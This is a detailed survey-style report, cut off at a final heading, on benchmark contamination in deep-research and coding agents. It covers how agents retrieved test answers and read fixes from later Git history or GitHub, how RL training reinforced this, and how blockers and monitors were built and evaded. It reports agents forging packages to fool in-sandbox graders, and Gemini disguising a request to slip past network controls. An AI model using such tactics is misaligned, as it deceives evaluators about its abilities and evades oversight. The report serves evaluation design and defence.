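Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined both the addresses and the contents of retrieved pages in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six medical tests. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to test material, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The agent retrieved question and answer together for about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent test, but for 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older one based on Indian medical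 entrance exams. A 15-point fall on 24% of the questions would lower the whole score by 3.6 points, so the small effect that Han and colleagues measured does not carry over to every test.

A suspicious web address in the search results did not reliably indicate that the agent had benefited. On MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, the agent scored 88% on questions with such an address in the results and 93% on the others. Finding the actual answer made a large difference. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time at the point when it found the test's answer and 79% of the time afterwards, although the 19% figure treats steps where the agent had not yet proposed an answer as wrong.

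Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 HLE questions. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole set (24.8%) and its score on the questions with no suspicious web address (20.8%). Some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the whole set and this subset. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points.

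Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but it had very little room to improve because it scored 97% without search. An agent can also have access to a test's answers and never fetch them, so *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats an open search route as evidence only that the agent could have found the answers.

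*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect more clearly because it measured accuracy before and after blocking test material. It used BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions that require long searches for obscure facts. It counted a leak only if a run targeted a suspicious address or search term and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question.

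| Model | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking | Overall fall, in points | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.3% → 70.8% | 0.5 | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 64.2% → 64.1% | 0.1 | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% |
| BigBang-V1 | 70.2% → 69.6% | 0.6 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 68.6% → 65.9% | 2.7 | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% |
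| Agents-A1 | 63.4% → 58.3% | 5.1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% |

Agents-A1's score fell 45 points on 11.2% of its runs, which accounts for its overall drop of 5.1 points. This put it behind Pang and colleagues' own model, which scored 61.6% with the blocks in place. They have an interest in that comparison and give no leakage rate for their own model. The other four models kept their order. In some of the leaks, the agent found records of earlier agents solving the same questions, so the public web was also carrying information from one run to another.

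### Whether finding the answer is a fault

Pang and colleagues accept that, in everyday use, a search agent is meant to find published answers. A person who asks a question wants the right answer and may not care which page it came from. But a test score is also used as evidence of what the agent can do. Angulo and colleagues treat access to the answers as contamination only if the agent reaches the score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

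*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that presents HLE, places the test at the frontier of human knowledge. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* quotes the test's designers as saying that the questions "cannot be quickly answered by internet retrieval". An agent that copies the answer from a dataset has retrieved it quickly, so it is fairly clear that its score no longer reflects expert reasoning.

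SimpleQA is a less clear case. Its questions ask for short facts, and an agent with a search tool will look most of them up anyway. The agent uses much the same skill whether it finds a fact in an encyclopedia or in a copy of the test.

The objection is strongest for BrowseComp, which is meant to test searching. But its questions are hard because an agent has to find scattered clues and combine them. A user's new question will not have an answer key online, so a score that depends on one overstates how useful the agent will be.

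Wang and colleagues report that Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources, retrieved no leaked answers for 100 MedQA questions but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from published research articles. A doctor with a medical question would hope to find the article behind it, though. Whether the leakage undermines the score depends on whether the test is meant to measure reasoning about evidence or finding it.

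### What the remedies cost

Blocking sites known to host the answers is the easiest remedy. *MCP-Flow* (2025) describes a very simple version that deletes the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from search queries when an agent takes GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Pang and colleagues filter queries, results and page addresses. Somebody has to know where the copies are for blocking to work, and blocking all of Hugging Face or GitHub also removes pages that an agent could use without cheating.

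By reviewing transcripts, developers can catch some cases where an agent found a copy of the test that they hadn't blocked. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's HLE results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company blocked known sources in both search and page retrieval. Another Claude model then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked answers wrong when it confirmed that the agent had found them online. This is stricter than rerunning those questions, because the agent might have solved some of them without help. Publishing transcripts would let outsiders check the work, but it can also spread the questions. Scale AI released its logs on Hugging Face only to users who share their contact details and accept its conditions.

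Withholding a test's answers removes the need to find every copy, as long as nobody leaks them. GAIA's organisers publish the answers to one part of the test and keep the rest on a scoring server. This is less convenient for researchers, who cannot score the hidden part themselves. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) and *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) both use the public part. The second paper acknowledges that an agent could retrieve the answers, and relies on an audit of its runs. Withholding also cannot remove copies of answers that were already released. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which someone had removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers keep a test out of their training data.

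Replacing the live web with a fixed document collection closes the environment more completely. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), by Chen, Ma and colleagues, has every agent search the same 100,195 stored documents, so the designers know what material agents can find. Using the same documents also helps separate the model's skill from the quality of its search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a better search tool.

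Fourteen student annotators spent over 400 hours building the collection, or about half an hour for each question kept. The team kept only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions because it could not collect or verify enough evidence for the others. OpenAI's o3 had proposed most of the supporting pages, so the selection may favour questions that such a model can research. The agents also don't have to deal with the size of the live web or with pages that change. *DRBench Pro* (2026) describes an option that takes less work, a dated copy of the English Wikipedia with the models' own web search switched off, but this suits only questions that Wikipedia can answer.

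Blocking and fixed collections do not remove what a model already knows. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without any search. New questions prevent models from relying on prior knowledge or finding the test's answers online, but only for a time. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before the test was built. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two tests took people about the same effort.

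Building LiveBrowseComp took a lot of human work. Writers had to document every page they visited, and reviewers checked each answer and searched for older sources that would make the recent ones unnecessary. Three other people then tried each question, and the team discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. The test is available on Hugging Face, and the work has to be repeated as copies of the questions spread and models learn newer facts.

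## Coding agents that read the fix from a project's later history

Questions about public facts get easier to cheat on as copies of the answers spread. Many tests of coding agents have this problem from the start, because their designers build them from real bugs that somebody has already fixed. The fix is usually on the public web, and it may also be inside the sandbox, in the project's version history.

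### How a fixed bug becomes a task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from twelve popular Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software developers checked by hand. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes how the designers built each task. They started with a merged pull request, which is a code change that the project's maintainers have accepted. The change had to resolve a reported issue and include new or modified tests. They then restored the project to its state before the change.

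The rest works as in the date task. The accepted change is the reference fix, and the agent does not see it. The hidden tests include those that failed because of the bug and others that passed before the fix and should still pass.

Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so current copies of the projects contain years of later work, including the fixes.

### Why the later commits stayed in the sandbox

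Most software projects record their history with a program called Git. Each commit in that history is a snapshot of the whole project, with a message from its author and a link to the commit before it. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. A branch normally points to the latest work, while a tag usually marks a published release. A remote is a stored link to another copy of the project, such as the public one on GitHub. Copying a project with Git normally copies its entire history as well as the current files.

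Suppose the date library's history consists of four commits, from oldest to newest:

A → B → C → D

B is the last version with the leap-year bug, C contains the fix, and a tag marks D as the next release. A designer who copies the project today gets all four. Rewinding it to B restores the old files and moves the branch back without deleting C or D. SWE-bench's designers also deleted the remote, the link through which Git fetches new commits. Doing the same in the date library would still leave C and D on the disk. The tag would still point to D, which links back to C. An agent that listed the full history would see the fix, probably with a message describing the bug.

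Deleting the tag would not be enough either. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that Git keeps commits that no name points to until a clean-up removes them. By default, the clean-up leaves recent commits and any listed in Git's log of where its branches used to point. The designer has to clear all of these or give the agent a new history that never contained the later commits.

Like the second chess engine, the later commits count as an outside resource even though they were already in the sandbox. But an agent may come across them innocently, since programmers often read a project's history to find out why a line of code is there. Gui therefore treats routinely reading the full history as legitimate, and considers an agent to be reward hacking only when it seeks out the later commits to find the fix.

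### The leak in SWE-bench Verified

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's public issue tracker that agents could see later changes to the projects they were repairing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to fix a bug in version 5.2.4 of pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. It found the later commit that fixed the bug, then wrote that the maintainers had already fixed the problem in later versions and that it needed to apply the same fix to this one.

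Members of the SWE-bench team called the flaw an ordinary bug. They had written code to remove the later history and thought that was enough. They had also read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and they thought only recent models had begun to exploit it. They believed it had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but that estimate came from a quick search, and they had no automatic way to check older transcripts. CAISI's count in its own logs was also low.

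The team corrected the fault by removing the later history from its images, the templates from which each sandbox starts. Other developers then had to replace their copies. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, confirms the fault and describes Xiaomi's switch to the new images, partly because a model trained on the old ones could earn reward by reading the fix in the later history.

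In November 2025, the team also compared submitted solutions with the reference fixes. On average, 6.7% of a submission's solutions to SWE-bench Verified contained the reference fix word for word, apart from comments, according to SWE-bench (2025). The highest rate was 13%, excluding one submission that reached 78.7%. That submission's file included 1,736 solutions to tasks outside the Verified set, and its rate on the 500 Verified tasks was 3.2%.

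This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often agents read the fix. The reference fixes for the easiest tasks change only five lines on average, so an agent can easily write the same lines independently. An agent can also read a fix and then rewrite it, which leaves no exact match.

### Datacurve's finding on SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its sandboxes also contained the commits with the fixes, according to public reports from 2025 and 2026 that Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI's later revision of the test.

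In May 2026, the startup Datacurve published a measurement of how often coding agents read the fix from a project's later history. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and ran each of ten model configurations three times on every task, or about 90 runs per model. A language model then judged whether each run had solved the problem or had passed by reading the answer.

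Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each read the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. Such runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. The rate for Google's Gemini models was around 1%, and the judge found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

The difference between Claude and GPT is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain. Twelve percent of 90 runs is about 11 runs, which implies roughly 60 passes for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.6. With so few passes, each percentage has a standard error of 5 points or more, so the figures do not show that Opus 4.6 copied more often than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 could have a true rate of 3% and still produce no cases in 90 runs. The standard errors should be somewhat larger, because three runs of the same task are not independent.

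Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result. It published these figures while launching DeepSWE, a rival coding test on which GPT-5.5 came first. But it released its tasks and transcripts, so other researchers can check the judge's decisions.

### Cursor's rerun

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer, studied the problem on a larger scale in 2026. Jain reports two measurements in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. In the first, an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's later history; Cursor was still using images from before SWE-bench's repair. Among the runs that passed,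 63% had retrieved the fix.

Some agents found more than the fix. One reached a copy of SWE-bench that also showed the hidden tests, and another obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. In a task from 2019 about the program jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the sandbox's copy of jq, but the bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

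For the second measurement, Cursor reran the tests in a stricter harness. The harness replaced the project's history with a single commit before the agent started and restored the original history only for scoring. It also blocked network access except to an allow-list of package registries, the public servers from which programs download their dependencies.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. The next table gives all of Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test with tasks in several programming languages. The words in brackets show the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

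| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86% | 80.67% | 8.2 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.87% | 77.84% | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.74% | 78.60% | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (high) | 81.42% | 77.75% | 3.7 |
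| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33% | 75.72% | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 (low) | 75.89% | 72.64% | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11% | 75.22% | 0.9 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 77.30% | 74.70% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 76.80% | 73.30% | 3.5 |

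Every score fell in the strict harness, but by different amounts, so the ranking changed. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. The apparent progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at their highest setting, shrank from 14.8 points in the standard harness to 6.0 in the strict one. Moving Opus 4.8 from its lowest setting to its highest gained 11.7 points in the standard harness and 7.7 in the strict one, so about a third of the apparent benefit of more reasoning depended on access to the web or the project's history.

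Cursor has an interest in Jain's recommendation to build tests from non-public code, since he names the company's own CursorBench as an example. But he also reports that Cursor's own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and says the company no longer treats the model's standard score as reliable. Cursor would have had little reason to publish that if it wanted only to promote its model.

### What the gap between open and closed scores measures

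Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the environment was closed, a loss of 14.1 points, or about 16% of its original passes. Yet the auditor found that 63% of its passes had retrieved the fix. The two figures are compatible because an agent can look up a fix that it could also have worked out, and it can still pass those tasks in a closed environment.

Assuming that the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% pass rate, about 637 of 731 runs passed, and about 401 of those had retrieved the fix. In the strict harness, about 534 passed. Even if the model again passed all 236 tasks that it had passed without retrieving the fix, and also solved all 94 that it had failed, at least 204 of the 534 passes must have been on tasks where it had previously retrieved the fix. It therefore solved at least half of those 401 tasks without looking up the fix in the strict run,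 though some of these solutions may have come from memory.

Dan and colleagues report a more direct comparison from Scale AI's own work. A leading model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so copying had made the difference between passing and failing on about a third.

The results for Opus 4.6 show most clearly why measuring the score gap between open and closed environments can't replace auditing the runs. Datacurve's judge attributed a quarter of the model's reviewed passes on SWE-Bench Pro to reading the project's history, yet Cursor found that blocking both the history and the network lowered the model's score by less than one point. Differences in harnesses and samples may explain part of the conflict, but Opus 4.6 may also have mostly copied fixes it could have written itself.

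Other things can widen or narrow the gap, roughly as follows:

open score − closed score = passes that needed the known fix + passes that needed other material + effects of changed behaviour + chance

The other material includes legitimate documentation. Programmers look up the manual when they use an unfamiliar library, but an agent in Cursor's strict harness could not. Earlier commits can also help an agent understand old code, but Cursor removed those along with the later ones. Some tasks don't work offline at all. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes the group's closed version of that benchmark, lists tests that need the network among the typical reasons for leaving out 16 of the 500 tasks.

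The GPT models' results suggest how large this effect might be. Under the restrictions, they lost 1.1 to 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, although Datacurve had found no copying by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. If they did not look up fixes on the web either, most of the drop came from losing legitimate resources or from chance. But Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, so analysts cannot subtract a fixed amount from every model's gap.

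Faults in the tests can also widen the gap. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The audit's human reviewers flagged 34.1% of the tasks. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault they named most often was that the tests were too weak. The other flagged tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, have faults that can make correct work fail, such as a hidden test that requires a detail the instructions never mention.

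An agent that doesn't look up the fix should fail many of these tasks. But Opus 4.8 failed only 12.9% of all tasks in the open harness, so it must have passed at least nearly half of the faulty quarter. It may have learned what the hidden tests check by reading the fix, but it could also have relied on memory or guessed well. Part of its drop in score in the strict harness may therefore come from tasks that were nearly impossible without the fix. Failing those tasks is weak evidence that the model lacks skill.

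The standard error of a score near 80% on 731 tasks is about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain a one-point fall, but a 14-point fall is far too large to be noise. Dan and colleagues cite another team's closed version of SWE-Bench Pro, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes.

### How agents behave in a closed environment

Agents may also work differently when the fix is unavailable. Gui tested nine models in a sandbox with no later commits and no network, on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, mostly on the harder tasks. They looked for later commits, then for deleted ones, and then for newer copies of the code elsewhere on the disk. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one of these searches on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. No model searched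 when the task was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Searching can take effort away from fixing the bug, so a score from a closed sandbox may understate what an agent could do if it worked on the bug from the start.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its behavior fitted Gui's categories on only one task, when it checked the installed packages while fixing a build failure, as any engineer might have done. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's audit makes this doubtful, since the same model retrieved fixes in well over half of its runs there. Gui's agents could only read the code and propose a plan, and their tasks came from a private collection. The instructions also differed, and Jain notes that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. A model's rate of copying in one setup may therefore not carry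 over to another.

Some agents responded to a closed network by gaming the grader. Dan and colleagues saw Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling forge software packages that they could not download. The forgeries passed when the scoring program ran in the agent's own sandbox, because it used the altered files. They failed when the researchers applied only the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the project and scored that. In another run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model's own server, and the network controls blocked it. If the researchers had scored only in the sandbox, some agents would have gamed the grader instead of importing outside resources, and their runs would still have been recorded as passes.

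### Ways to isolate the history

Test designers now close the history in several ways, and they differ in how much legitimate material they leave.

| Version of the test | What the agent sees of the history | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified | Everything up to the original issue | None |
| CAIS's SWE-Bench Pro | A single commit | Open, with GitHub's main addresses blocked |
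| Cursor's strict harness | A single commit | Package registries only |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | A history without the fixing commit | The model's own server only |

The second row comes from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. CAIS describes agents that had used both the project's history and the network to find fixes. Its version of the benchmark moves the original history to a hidden folder and restores it for scoring. The history therefore stays in the sandbox while the agent works, and an agent that searches the whole disk, like those in Gui's study, might find it. CAIS warns that more powerful models may find ways around its safeguards.

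Epoch AI's approach keeps the earlier history, which an agent can use as a programmer would. But the designer has to find and remove every trace of the later commits, and SWE-bench's team initially missed some. Replacing the history with a single new commit is harder to get wrong, but it also removes the earlier history.

As with the search tests, none of these measures affects what a model remembers. OpenAI found in 2026 that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench tasks. Gui describes a run in which GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's maintainers had fixed a bug, failed to download the fix, and worked out a solution from the code. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks without access to the history or the network. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the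 models, so this score may include some recall.

### Strict harnesses and private code

The alternative to a strict harness is to use code whose fix was never public. Jain favours this because agents can then keep the tools they would have in real work. For example, they can read documentation on the web without any risk of finding the answer there. SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks from 18 private code bases, and Scale AI publishes the results but not the tasks.

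Tests built from private code still need to keep agents away from the project's later history. Superconductor, a company that sells such tests, found that agents had obtained the answers in a benchmark built from a company's own finished work. Of 49 contaminated solutions, 12 came from agents that went beyond the history in the sandbox and searched GitHub for the original change. One Grok 4.5 agent found the branch with the solution, downloaded it and inspected its files. Although the code was private, the agents had access to the company's GitHub repository.

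Outsiders also can't check a private test for faulty tasks. OpenAI and Scale AI found hundreds in SWE-Bench Pro because they could examine its tasks. A company that ranks its own model on private code is asking its customers to trust that the test doesn't have similar faults.

Datacurve avoids some of these problems by writing new tasks for public projects and never submitting the solutions to those projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 such tasks from 91 projects, which agents attempt without internet access. The agents' copy of each project contains only the starting commit. Writing new tasks takes more work than collecting old bugs. Because Datacurve has published the full dataset, later models may also learn the solutions in training.

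A test designer who wants to compare many companies' models on tasks that anyone can inspect will probably have to use public code and a strict harness, and accept that the conditions are artificial. A company choosing an agent for its own programmers has better reason to use private code and leave the web open, as long as it first removes the code's later history and blocks the agent's access to the repository that holds the finished work.

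## How training made a coding model better at fetching answers

Developers train and test coding agents on much the same kinds of bug fixes, so an agent that looks up a published fix during training can earn a reward and become more likely to do it again. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in February 2026, describes agents that learned to do this even though the team had tried to close off the project history before training began.

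### What the Qwen team saw

Qwen3-Coder-Next is an open-weight coding model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. Its developers trained several specialist models, then trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. They trained the software engineering specialist with reinforcement learning on real bug fixes, rewarding it for completing the task. They knew about the original history leak in SWE-bench, so they removed the remotes, branches and tags from each project.

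Later in training, some agents also tried to reconnect their copy of the project to its public GitHub repository, and others tried to download the code and its history directly. The team knew of no earlier report of this behaviour.

A two-panel figure tracks the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified during training with and without a countermeasure that the team calls a blocker. With the blocker, the average number of turns in a run rose from 50 to 130, where a turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. The team interprets the rise as a new ability to work on long tasks. Without the blocker, according to the caption, the agent learned by itself to retrieve the answer with various Git commands as it became more capable. Scores from that training therefore reflect both its ability to repair code and its ability to find an existing fix.

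The longer runs are only moderate evidence of greater skill. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a later model series, describes training in which the number of turns grew rapidly until more runs hit the length limit and the pass rate became hard to improve. When Xiaomi added a grader that compared the quality of solutions, the pass rate kept rising while the number of turns stayed roughly stable.

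### Why training strengthens a rare import

Consider again a version of the date task so hard that, of eight agents, only the one that downloads the published fix passes. The same advantage formula, without the tiny constant δ, also gives the value for the seven that worked on the bug and failed:

- mean reward = 1/8 = 0.125
- standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33
- advantage of the run that fetched the fix = (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.6
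- advantage of each other run = (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.4

This example is an illustration, not the Qwen team's published algorithm. Developers calculate advantages in different ways. Xiaomi subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.875 and −0.125 here. The signs are the same, so the update still favours the fetch.

In a simple version of the method, the advantage applies to everything the model wrote during a run. The update therefore strengthens every step of the successful run, including ordinary steps like opening the file with the bug. But if all eight agents opened that file, the step also receives about −0.38 seven times, which roughly cancels the +2.6. Only the successful run contains the download, so nothing offsets its positive advantage. The update also weakens steps that appear only in the other seven runs, even if one of those agents had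 nearly found the bug.

Even rare fetching can have this effect. Suppose agents fetch the fix in 1% of their runs on tasks they cannot otherwise solve. About 7.7% of groups of eight will contain at least one fetch (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other 92%, every run fails, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. All the learning from these tasks therefore comes from groups where at least one agent fetched the answer. At a fetch rate of 10%, about 57% of groups contain a fetch. The advantage of each fetch shrinks as more agents in a group do it, and it falls to zero when all eight do. But an honest solution gets no more reward than a fetched one, so the reward does not push the model back toward honest work.

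How developers choose tasks can make this worse. Xiaomi discards groups of runs that all pass or all fail, because they provide no useful signal. The Qwen team estimates how often agents pass each task and removes the very easy ones and the noisy failures. Both are sensible ways to save computing power, but a single successful fetch can make an impossible task look like one at the edge of the model's ability. Gui discovered the problem when he selected tasks with widely varying rewards to find hard ones for training. In the transcripts, he found models searching the project history for the solution.

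The same mechanism may help explain why the Qwen team saw new routes late in training. The reward can strengthen a method only after the agent has succeeded with it at least once, and a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. Looking up the fix also works on almost any public project, whereas understanding one bug may help little with the next.

### The blocker and what it can miss

The Qwen team's blocker stops any tool call that contains both a repository link and a keyword for a network command, then returns a message naming the prohibited action. The agent can continue the run and still earn a reward by repairing the code. If the agent in the worked example cannot solve the task honestly, all eight runs score 0, and the update neither encourages nor discourages the attempted download.

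The team thought cutting off the network completely was unreasonable, because agents need it to set up their environments, read documentation and install packages. A keyword rule allows these uses and takes little compute to apply to a very large number of runs.

The evidence that the blocker worked is weaker than the evidence of the original problem. The team inspected transcripts by hand and concluded that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" the behaviour, but it does not say how many transcripts it read or how it chose them. If reviewers had read 100 randomly chosen runs and found no cases, the true rate could still have been about 3%, three times the starting rate in the example above.

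The rule also checks only the wording of a call, not where the data come from or whether they contain the fix. It can therefore miss a later release of the project in a package registry, a copy on another site, or a download by a program that the agent wrote. It may also block downloads of dependencies that the agent legitimately needs. Any fetch that gets past the rule still earns the full reward, so training can favour the routes that the rule does not cover.

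The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* lists the removal of remotes, branches and tags among the protections for the final tests, but it does not say whether the blocker was also on. The model scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified with each of three harnesses. If the blocker was off, those tests relied on protections that had already not been enough in training.

### The team's later measurements

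*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 study by the Qwen team on how to reward coding agents, reports that agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of training runs. The team used another model, Qwen-Turbo, to review the runs automatically. The runs with retrieved solutions passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, and accounted for about 5% of all passes. By the time the study was published, the team was also switching off the network for tasks that did not need it.

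Agents searched the project history much more often, in 21.1% of runs, but passed only 56.6% of those runs. The team had removed the later commits, so there was usually nothing to find. These comparisons cannot show how much retrieval helped, because agents may use it on tasks that are easier or harder than average.

The team also introduced a monitor that examines the whole transcript, including commands, network access and opened files, not just the wording of single tool calls. It penalises the parts of a run that match a list of suspicious patterns. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent reads new transcripts and adds recurring shortcuts to the list. The table compares Qwen-Turbo after training without and with this monitor. A clean pass did not trigger the monitor, and the total includes both clean and flagged passes.

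| Test | All passes | Flagged passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% → 61.1% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 40.2% → 60.5% |

The average total fell by almost 8 points while clean passes rose by 20. A developer looking only at the total would have chosen the model that relied more on shortcuts. The team also tracked both models during training and found that, without the monitor, the total could stay high while clean passes fell sharply in the late stages, as expected from the worked example.

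The same monitor provided both the training penalty and the measurement, so an agent that had learned to avoid its patterns would appear not to fetch answers. The fall in total passes is some evidence against this, since an agent that could fetch answers just as well undetected would probably have kept its passes. The 20-point rise also overstates the gain in skill, because it counts every flagged pass by the unmonitored model as a failure, although that model could probably have solved some of those tasks without help.

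### Similar reports from other developers

Other developers reported much the same behaviour later in 2026. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, reports that agents obtained the original source code from the project history, GitHub and package downloads. Some used a programming language's own networking functions, which a rule based on the names of common download programs could miss. The developers hid the project history and limited network access to an allow-list.

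*One to More, More to One* (2026) reports that an audit of early unrestricted runs found agents reconnecting projects to their public repositories and searching hosting sites for the fix. The developers removed the later history but kept the older tags, because some projects use them to determine their version number and may not build without them. They also scan each complete transcript for signs that the agent looked for the answer elsewhere.

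Closing the network does not remove answers that are already in the sandbox. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents copied the missing function from files left by an earlier build of the project, or from a second copy of the source code. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and asks the agent to rebuild it. One agent found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which specifies its inputs and output. Another agent reconstructed a programming interface from compiled Java code. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents.

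Xiaomi's defences are the most extensive of these. In one of its examples, an agent that had to repair the testing tool pytest instead installed a newer release and read the corrected source. The Qwen team's keyword rule would probably have missed this, since installing a package does not require a repository link. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leftover files, and had a "hack agent" search the environments for remaining answers. The hack agent repeatedly found routes to answers that the developers had missed, and they kept cleaning the environments until it found no more.

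During training, Xiaomi also sets a run's reward to zero if its grader confirms that the agent depended on a leaked answer. It does this before calculating the advantages. In the worked example, all eight rewards would then be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If another agent had solved the task honestly, its run would receive the +2.6 and the copier's would receive −0.4, so training would reinforce the honest solution instead of the copying.

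Confirmed cases of copying stayed below 2% of runs throughout Xiaomi's final training. With roughly 25,000 runs per training step, there could still have been up to 500 confirmed cases in each step, though none earned a reward. These numbers exclude copying that the grader missed.

All these reports come from the developers themselves, and most give examples instead of rates. But the teams describe such similar behaviour that it is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. Gui argues that the searches he saw in his sealed sandbox came from a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments that leaked the answer. He could not test this directly because he studied finished models, not their training. The Qwen team's results make his explanation more plausible, because the team observed the behaviour during training and greatly reduced it in later tests by penalising it. A model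 might still have picked up the idea elsewhere, for example from discussions in which programmers look up an existing fix.

### ROME: computing power flowing out

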